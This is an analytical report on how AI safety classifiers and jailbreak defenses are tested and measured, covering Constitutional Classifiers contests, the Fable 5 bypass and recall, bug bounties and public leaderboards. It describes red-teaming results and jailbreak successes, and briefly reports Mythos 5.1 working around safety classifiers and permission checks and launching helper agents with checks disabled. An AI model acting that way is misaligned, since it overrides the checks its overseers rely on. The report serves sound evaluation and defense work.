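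Random samples of traffic are nearly useless for measuring misses. In the example with 10 million conversations, the classifier misses 5 harmful ones among the roughly 9.9 million it doesn't flag. Someone who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding one. Operators therefore have to measure misses with requests they already know are harmful, including some from attackers who adapt.

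Evaluators should also break down the results by language, field and user group, because an acceptable average can hide a high false alarm rate in one group. Suppose 1% of conversations are in one language and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of those, but only 0.05% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.1%, yet speakers of that language get false alarms 100 times as often as other users. Each group needs its own large sample. The Fable 5 test found no blocks in 15 computer security questions, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of 18%.

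## Checking the deployed system

Researchers usually test a classifier by itself on a fixed set of texts, but customers and attackers use a product that also includes a chat model, other filters, account permissions and the code that connects them. A miss rate that is accurate for the classifier alone can therefore be wrong for the product.

### What changes between the component and the product

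The code connecting a classifier to the rest of the system can fail even when the classifier works. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a contest in which one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The cause was a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words, after the output classifier had flagged an answer. In a test of the classifier alone, those answers would have counted as caught.

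A product may also answer with a different model than the customer chose, as when Fable 5 falls back to Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions were unaffected, but the fallback rate depends heavily on the task. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* charts rates as high as 100%, on ProgramBench. A "Fable 5" score on that test would partly or wholly measure Opus 4.8.

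Long tasks affect both false alarms and missed harm. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, independently, it will interrupt 26% of harmless 300-step tasks. A long task also gives the classifier many chances to detect harm, though it may do so late. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in attacking known flaws in a browser engine. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on this benchmark, after an average of 27 turns. These figures don't show how much of the attack Fable 5 had completed by then. Anthropic infers from the consistent flags that Fable 5 is about as capable as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, and reports no separate scores for it. Scoring the finished work, including the turns before the switch to Opus 4.8, would test that inference.

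Models that use tools can act in ways that a classifier never evaluates. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, a later model, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, but a test that only gives a classifier texts to label could not have found them.

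Anthropic offers Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to selected organizations that defend important software. Fable 5's miss rate doesn't apply to these organizations' accounts, so a threat model for the whole service should include an attacker who steals one.

Products also change after the test. Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic replaced a safeguard that limited the model's help with building advanced language models. The first version gave users no sign that it had acted, and Anthropic changed it after complaints, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. Tests run on June 9 and June 12 would have measured different products with the same name. A new base model can also weaken a product. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, although the added safeguards closed the gap.

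### Why two miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, and either one can block a request. It's tempting to conclude that together they miss 10% × 10% = 1%. That holds only if their failures are independent, meaning that the second filter does as well on requests the first one missed as on any others. If m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses, then

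share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

For two filters that each miss 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Harmful requests that both filters miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Two filters' misses are likely to be somewhat correlated, because developers often train filters on similar data and some requests are hard for any filter. Suppose 10% of attacks are in a language that neither filter handles well. Each filter misses 91% of those and 1% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the filters fail independently within each group, 8.3% of all attacks get past both (0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01²). An attacker who discovers the weakness will use only that language and get past both filters 83% of the time.

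The multiplication fails for a different reason in a cascade, where the second filter checks only the requests that the first one escalates. A harmful request gets through if either filter misses it. The next table assumes that the filters' errors are independent and that each filter has a 10% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate.

| | Either filter can block | Both filters must flag |
|---|---|---|
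| Harmful requests missed | 1% | 19% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 2% | 0.01% |

Cascades are popular because they reduce false alarms and computing costs. Operators have to set the first filter's threshold low enough that it escalates nearly everything harmful.

Testers can avoid these assumptions by running the same attacks against the full system and against versions with a layer removed. Sharma and colleagues did this with a random tenth of the prompts from their contest. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16%. Safety training cut this to 14%, adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and then adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. So the output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the earlier layers. To judge whether the two classifiers fail independently, we would also need the output classifier's result without the input classifier.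 If the output classifier had cut the rate from 14% to 2% without the input classifier, independence would predict 0.3% for the two together.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives more direct evidence on dependence between monitors, from about 7,000 recorded exchanges. The scores of a linear probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. This is a good reason to mix different kinds of monitor. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks they then scored it on. They also limited the conversations to 20,000 tokens, so the result may not hold for longer ones.

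### Constitutional Classifiers and the public challenge

To build a Constitutional Classifier, Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the constitution), has a language model generate examples of each, and trains a classifier on them. Anthropic announced the method in February 2025 with two main results, each from a different system. Attackers spent over 3,000 hours on one system without finding a universal jailbreak. On the other, the classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% while raising refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The paper also describes a third system.

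| | Prototype | Improved version, same topics | Improved version, chemical weapons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | Sample of prompts from the prototype's contest | Generated jailbreaks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Fewer successes than against the prototype | Success cut from 86% to 4.4% |
| Traffic refused | About 44% | About 1.74% | 0.38 points more than with no classifiers |

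The 3,000 hours of testing are evidence about a prototype, not a product, because no company could sell a chatbot that refuses 44% of its traffic. The improved classifiers' 0.38-point increase in refusals applies only to chemical weapons. When they also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as the prototype did, they refused more than four times as much. The 0.38-point increase also amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, too few to distinguish from chance.

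The contest offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Nobody managed all ten, but nine of the 113 reports got answers to more than six. Willison complained at the time that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. A universal jailbreak is still the greater danger for weapons that take many steps to build, so Anthropic's target was reasonable. The paper also publishes the partial results, so readers with other threat models can use the test.

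Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system meant to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

Attackers spent a similar number of hours on both tests, but they found no universal jailbreak against the prototype and at least one in the public challenge. The prototype's high refusal rate may explain this, but the tests also differed in other ways. The challenge had more participants and fewer questions, and an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers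 unchanged all week, though it could have updated a live product. Those conditions favored the attackers, but the result still shows how much the stopping time matters, because a company that ended the test on the fifth day could have truthfully announced that nobody had passed.

### The 2026 successor

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, Anthropic first attacked its own version of the old design again and found 13 high-risk jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight. The old design checked requests and answers separately, so Anthropic replaced it with classifiers that check them together. It then added a first stage that uses less compute, and finally used a linear probe as that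 stage.

| System | Model it guarded | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads both sides | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. The final system has the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks per attempt in the table, but that rate is based on only one jailbreak. If the final system were no stronger than the old design, and attempts were independent, a result at least this favorable to it would occur about 15% of the time. In the same comparison with the cascade,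 such a result would occur about half the time. The guarded models and some of the questions and prizes also changed between tests. The results are therefore better evidence that the final system is at least fairly strong than that it is the strongest.

Anthropic announced that the new system refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original, comparing a rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. But the old design refused only 0.073% in the newer study, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more harmless requests than either of the intermediate ones. Its clearest advantage is that it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

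The paper's versions also differ. An abstract on the conference's website calls the cascade without a probe "production-grade" and reports that no attack on it got detailed answers to all eight questions. The full paper describes the later system with the probe, and a footnote adds that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Someone who read only the abstract could attribute the earlier system's results to the product and miss the cascade's most important failure.

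### What testers attacked before Fable 5's launch

Anthropic based Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards on the same design, in which a probe screens all traffic and a classifier examines whatever the probe escalates. Anthropic wrote that its own teams, the US and UK governments and private organizations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. But SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* shows that they didn't all attack the same system.

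| Tester | System and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for specific, simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards, 20 hours | No success at creating ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of the safeguards, five days | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| Unnamed partner | Launch version, 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
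| UK AI Security Institute | Launch version, about two days | Jailbreak for single requests within hours, later extended to several steps, but no complete long attack |

Testing the safeguards on Opus 4.8 is useful, but it isn't a test of Fable 5. A probe reads one model's internal signals, so the two models presumably use different probes. Fable 5, the stronger model, might also complete a task in ways that Opus 4.8 can't.

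The UK institute made the most worrying progress on the launch version. It cautioned that its results were interim and that the time it took doesn't measure how strong the safeguards are, partly because it was still adapting its methods to long tasks. Its result and the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak are both true, but a customer who heard only the claim might have been surprised by what happened next.

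### The bypass and the recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around its safeguards. They had used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

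Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and minor. In its tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It also argued that getting a probably harmless request through the classifiers' safety margin is much less serious than getting help with an attack. In a later list of what the classifiers should block, Anthropic rates finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other models can already find them and high-risk if they can't.

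According to Anthropic, the government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail. The Center for AI Safety's case for worrying is that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if people can easily bypass them, the public release carries much of the same danger. On this view, the vulnerabilities matter less than the evidence that someone got past the safeguards within days.

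Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that these particular outputs gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced more on a harder target. Testers could settle this by trying the technique on tasks where the models' scores differ widely. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.75 of 16 possible markers of progress, and Opus 4.8 captured 5.56. If Fable 5 scored about 5.5 with the technique, the bypass would look minor, while a score near 10 would support the government's concern. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but its evidence was the set of vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

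Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, which may explain the lack of methods or figures. Without these, readers can't tell how hard CAISI tried to bypass the safeguards. The verdict also covers both the version that Amazon had bypassed and its replacement, so it doesn't show how much the replacement improved.

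The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, but that remark gave no test result.

### What "over 99%" covers

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. If the figure is right, this is a real and fast improvement, because someone who copies the technique will now almost always fail.

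The post doesn't report the number of trials or how much they varied. By the rule of three, the claim needs about 300 independent trials with no failures, though 1,000 with no more than four would also support it. A thousand copies of one prompt would show only that the classifier detects that prompt. Testing whether it detects the behavior itself requires trials with new wording, other programming languages and longer tasks. Even those trials wouldn't show how well it works against someone who knows about the new classifier and changes the technique.

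"Blocked" here also means only that the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the user may still get the information unless that model's safeguards stop the request. This may be acceptable if the information is low-risk, but then the 99% measures how often Fable 5 doesn't handle the request, not how often the user fails to get it.

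Anthropic acknowledged extra false alarms in routine coding and debugging but gave no rate for them. It lists secure coding and debugging among the uses that the classifiers aren't meant to block. If customers send a million harmless coding requests a day, a rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 2% would send 10,000 more of them a day to the weaker model, whether or not anybody tries Amazon's technique. A classifier could reach 99% by flagging most requests that mention software flaws.

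### Testing the product

Testers should use the product as its customers do, through an ordinary account. If customers can reach it through an app, a coding tool and an API, each route needs its own test, because the safeguards may respond differently. Accounts with special permissions also need separate tests. Testers should run each task to the end, so that the results include any fallback and any text that reaches the user after a safeguard flags something.

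Testers also need to record the model that produced each answer. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic investigated another claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 and concluded that the model hadn't produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A log of which model wrote each answer would have settled the first point immediately.

The results should cover the model both with and without its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from FAR.AI, argues for this because either result alone leaves out part of the risk. In its tests, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests. But o1 answered 70–75% of questions about hazardous chemistry correctly and Gemini 45%, so a failure of o1's safeguards would matter more. GPT-4o knew about as much as o1 but complied half the time. As of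 early 2025, OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1, Anthropic only results without safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google only results with them for Gemini 1.5.

A product with a fallback needs a third row, for the fallback model alone. Here is an invented example.

| | Harmful tasks completed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, no safeguards | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
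| Product, with safeguards and fallback | 12 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Fallback model alone | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The safeguards prevent 48 of the 60 harmful completions, but also six harmless ones. The product is only slightly more dangerous than the fallback model, which the company already sells. Comparing the product only with the strong model would have shown the 80% cut, but not that most of the remaining harm was already available. Fable 5's reported tests include a comparison of the opposite kind. Of Anthropic's automated attacks, which used mostly simple tasks, 5.4% succeeded against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Because the underlying models differ, that gap doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards. Running the same attacks on Mythos 5 would come closer to isolating it.

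A test record should identify the base model, the version and threshold of each classifier, any added instructions, the tools the model could use, the account type, the route and the date. A company that keeps its thresholds secret can publish a version number instead, and change it whenever a threshold changes. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether a later jailbreak contradicts the test result or exploits a newer version.

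Each change then needs a new test in proportion to its size. After a small update to a classifier, the company can rerun stored attacks and a large sample of harmless requests. With 300 stored attacks, a rise in the success rate from 2% to 5% would mean about 15 successes instead of 6. Stored attacks can reveal that an old weakness has returned, but they are a static test, so a new base model, tool or kind of fallback also needs testing by attackers who can adapt. If an urgent fix has to go live before that testing is finished, the company can limit its claim to the technique it has tested and publish the wider results when it has them.

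## Deciding who should test, and with what access

When a company patches its safeguards, its own staff can start testing the patch the same day and read every log, but the company benefits if they find nothing. An outside tester with an ordinary account doesn't have that conflict of interest, but may not be able to tell which safeguard blocked a request. Readers of a test result should therefore know who ran the test, what access the testers had, and who decided whether to publish the result.

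### Six kinds of tester

The table describes common arrangements, which a particular contract can change.

| Tester | Incentive | Access | Right to publish | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the method | Show that it works | Everything about their own method | Usually full | Attacks they didn't think of when designing it |
| Company's internal team | Release on time without a later scandal | Usually the most, including logs and thresholds | The company decides | Assumptions shared with the designers |
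| Paid contractor | Please the client and keep a good name | Whatever the contract grants | The contract decides | Anything outside the agreed scope and hours |
| Bug bounty participant | Win a prize | Often just an account | Often none without consent | Flaws that earn no prize |
| Government institute | Protect the public and keep companies cooperating | Sometimes prototypes and unguarded models | Limited by agreements and secrecy | Everyday harms and false alarms |
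| Outside researcher | Publish a striking result | An account or a downloaded model | Full, within the law and terms of use | Which safeguard acted, and how it treats real traffic |

Developers want their defense to hold up, while an outside researcher gets more attention for breaking it and may make a small flaw sound serious. These motives matter much less if both sides agree on how many attacks succeeded.

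A paid test can still be a good one. When Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack Auto Mode, Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios beforehand, which is hard to arrange with a company's own testers. The bigger danger is that the company chooses which reports to publish. Suppose any one contractor has a 70% chance of breaking a product's safeguards. If the company hires five, there is an 83% chance that at least one fails to break them (1 − 0.7⁵), and the company can publish that report alone. Readers should ask how many tests the company commissioned, and whether it promised to publish them all before it knew the results.

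### When a company reports on its own model

Internal teams have enough access to run the best tests, but outsiders often can't tell whether they did. AI Lab Watch's 2025 critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models lacked dangerous abilities. The tests measured what the models could do rather than how well their safeguards worked, but such results can determine which safeguards a model gets. Anthropic, for example, concluded from its test results that Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need the company's stronger protections.

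The main complaint is that the companies published scores without explaining what score would have worried them. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI still placed the model below its high-risk threshold, without explaining how it reached that conclusion from the scores. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores to compare them with.

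AI Lab Watch also argues that the companies didn't try hard enough to get good performance out of their models. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on part of an AI research benchmark with Anthropic's setup, while the outside evaluator METR had got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on its own AI research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it gave the model several attempts instead of one. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with a better setup, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

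AI Lab Watch says it cherry-picked these cases, so they don't show how common the problem is. It also accepts that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, though it considers Meta's support for that conclusion poor. None of the companies seems to have published a reply. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with solid tests of some dangerous abilities, but found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

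The same faults can make a report on safeguards unreliable. A company's statement that its testers found no universal jailbreak means little if the company never said how many hours of failed attacks would be enough. Low-effort testing also errs in the company's favor, because it misses dangerous capabilities in the model and weaknesses in the defense.

### What bug bounties leave with the company

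A bug bounty pays people for finding failures, so they have no reason to go easy on the product. But the company still decides who may take part, how serious a finding is, and often whether anybody else hears about it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounties covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement and can't see the criteria the company uses to grade their work. Under Anthropic's terms, they need the company's consent to disclose even a jailbreak it has fixed.

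The terms on which testers can publish affect how far a company's public statements can be trusted. In February 2026, Anthropic said it knew of no recent public universal jailbreak. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people it pays to look for such jailbreaks can't publish them without permission.

Other developers offer less. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work and asks users to report bad answers from within its products. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automatic reply.

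Barton-Cooper and Gleave aren't neutral, since Gleave runs FAR.AI and both have had trouble getting companies to act on their findings. But readers can check the program terms they quote. Both writers also praise Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which pays nothing but requires no nondisclosure agreement and lets people publish once they and the company agree on timing.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

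Outside researchers can avoid such agreements by testing products that anyone can buy. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI attacked four models through their developers' public APIs: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500.

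The test had 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Language models wrote most of the goals, and outside experts reviewed the more technical half. Trying every variant on every goal for all four models would have taken about 2.2 million attempts, so FAR.AI dropped the weaker variants early.

| Stage | Goals per domain | Successes needed to pass |
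|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

A variant that passed all three stages counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The early stages should reject few good variants, because one that scores 75% overall has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage. But FAR.AI's judge misses about a quarter of real successes, so a variant might have to work on nearly every goal to reach the final bar of 75%.

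| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-chosen variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |

FAR.AI describes the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold, but the expert's pool of variants was half the size of the random pool. Per variant, the expert's choices worked about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced attacker could therefore expect to pay much less than random search would cost.

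The counts include every variant that was universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, makes the stronger claim that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The full report doesn't support this claim, because it found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### How finding nothing gives a minimum cost

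The $58 is the amount FAR.AI spent on the random search against Grok 4.5, about $3,700, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. That division is impossible when the count is zero, so FAR.AI used the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random variants works, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 of all possible variants do. Someone drawing variants at random would then need at least 333 of them on average, which gives

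minimum average cost = cost of testing one variant × variants tested / 3.

FAR.AI's figure is $14,200. If it rests on the 1,000 random variants, testing one costs about $43.

This is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay far less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 variants worked, testing 100 would cost about $4,300 and have a 26% chance of finding one that works. The limit also depends on how many variants FAR.AI tested. If it had tested only 100 and found none that worked, the same formula would have given a limit of about $1,400 for the same two models.

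The launch post's claim that the cost of breaking the models varied more than a hundredfold compares an average for Grok 4.5 with a lower limit calculated by a different formula. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who skips the early stages and fully tests every variant. The median across domains is $925 for Grok 4.5 and $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the lower limit for the other two models stays at $14,200. Those two therefore cost at least 15 times as much to break as Grok 4.5 and at least four times as much as Gemini. The ranking stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried, so it deserves more trust than the size of the gap.

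### Why passing is only a minimum

FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its leaderboard because running them on so many variants and goals would have cost too much. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, requires a model to resist only well-known attacks that other developers can already stop. The launch post calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health." Failing the standard is strong evidence that a model is badly defended, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the model is well defended.

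FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a few days after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had got the model to help with cyberattacks. In February, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had also announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI lists that method among those it excluded.

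The leaderboard also tested only chat, not agents that use tools. All of its goals were harmful, so it didn't measure false alarms. FAR.AI does pre-release testing for many developers and showed the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors. Both facts bear on its independence, though neither stopped it from publishing results that embarrassed two of the largest developers.

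### Two other public scoreboards

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security startup, covers more models and is updated more often, with 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks by early December 2026. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. In its single-attempt tests, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%.

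Gray Swan also runs public contests with prizes, which supply it with new attacks. In November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to about two dozen models. Roughly a quarter of the participants broke at least one model. The success rate per message ranged from 0.3% on the hardest model to 11.4% on the easiest.

Keeping test items private makes leakage less likely but prevents outsiders from checking whether the requests are harmful or the scores are correct. A developer that hosts its own model still receives the items whenever Gray Swan tests that model. Gray Swan says it publishes every result, which would rule out picking only the favorable ones. Its changelog for December 2 includes a prompt injection result for a model labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet," so it seems to be grading at least one system that carries its own name.

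Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on December 1. The index combines four public tests with one the firm wrote. It gives credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on the first. If the first counted twice as much in a simple average, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would tie with a model that did both 90% of the time, even though the first model refused twice as many harmless requests.

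Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is reasonable if the concern is an attacker who downloads the model, but it doesn't measure the protection a business gets by hosting the same model behind a filter. If an open-weight model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and the filter catches 15 of the other 20, the business's product stops 95, but Artificial Analysis's index would count only 80.

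The firm launched the index alongside a list of AI risks that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and with support from two dozen other companies, including Gray Swan. Several partners sell AI models or security products. Their advice helped determine which harms the index covers, so readers should check whether it includes the ones that matter to them. None of this shows that any partner influenced a score.

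The next table applies the three scoreboards to a claim about one new guard model.

| Scoreboard | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Whether a product that uses the guard model withstands common attacks | The guard model's own contribution, and its false alarms |
| Gray Swan | Whether attacks succeed less often after a release that includes it | Whether something else in the release caused the change |
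| Artificial Analysis | Whether a proprietary product that uses it balances refusals and answers well | Any benefit to open-weight models |

Supporting a claim about the guard model itself requires testing the same model with and without the guard. Gray Swan may come closest to doing this, if "Cygnet" means that it added its own safety product to a model it also tested without it. But Gray Swan would then be testing a product it sells.

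### Government testers

Government institutes sometimes get access that no other outsider has. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal policy guidance, its safety monitors, unreleased versions of its safeguards, and models with the guardrails removed. Anthropic gave British and American testers access to its classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the weaknesses they found, including a universal jailbreak that led the company to restructure its safeguards rather than fix a single flaw. With only an ordinary account, the testers might have found the same jailbreak but would have struggled more to explain why it worked.

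The published results are much less detailed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time needed rose from minutes to several hours, and that every system tested could still be bypassed.

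Luck alone probably doesn't explain a 40-fold gap. If two models were equally hard to break and successes came at random moments, the newer one would take at least 40 times as long in only about 1 in 41 comparisons. The gap is weaker evidence if the institute chose the most striking pair from many. A model can also be strong in only one area. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, UK AISI's Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harms. The ten-minute figure matters more to a company building a homework helper.

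In the US, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers may supply models with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements, so all five major US developers now take part voluntarily, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CIO Dive reported that the updated terms reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the president's AI plan, so CAISI answers to politicians and also depends on companies' cooperation. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that the government didn't disclose the agreements' details.

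In 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues were already complaining in *HELM Safety* that UK AISI had reported results for five models without naming them, so nobody else could check the findings. The two institutes have since published a joint assessment that names the model, Kimi K3, but UK AISI describes it as a test of cyber capability, not of safeguards.

### Grading a jailbreak's severity

Testers who find a jailbreak also have to rate its severity, because a simple count of successes treats a jailbreak that reveals a textbook fact the same as one that produces a working cyberattack. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a common scale. It rates jailbreaks by how much ability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works, and how easy it is to use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI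 jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the scale to CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws.

Anthropic had published a draft of such a scale a few months earlier, for cyber jailbreaks only. It scores the attacker's gain in ability, the breadth of that gain, the effort needed to use the jailbreak, and how easily someone could discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Graders may raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, but they may not lower it.

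That rule offers little protection if the company does the first scoring. A jailbreak that gives attackers no new ability gets level 0 whatever its other scores, and whether an ability is "new" depends on which other tools the grader compares it with. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds a famous software flaw. This would have been serious in 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but it would get level 0 now because every scanner detects it. The reasoning is sound, but it allows a company to lower a score by arguing that rival models are just as dangerous, as Anthropic did in the dispute over Fable 5. A published scale at least lets outsiders see which step they disagree with.

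### Secrecy and checking

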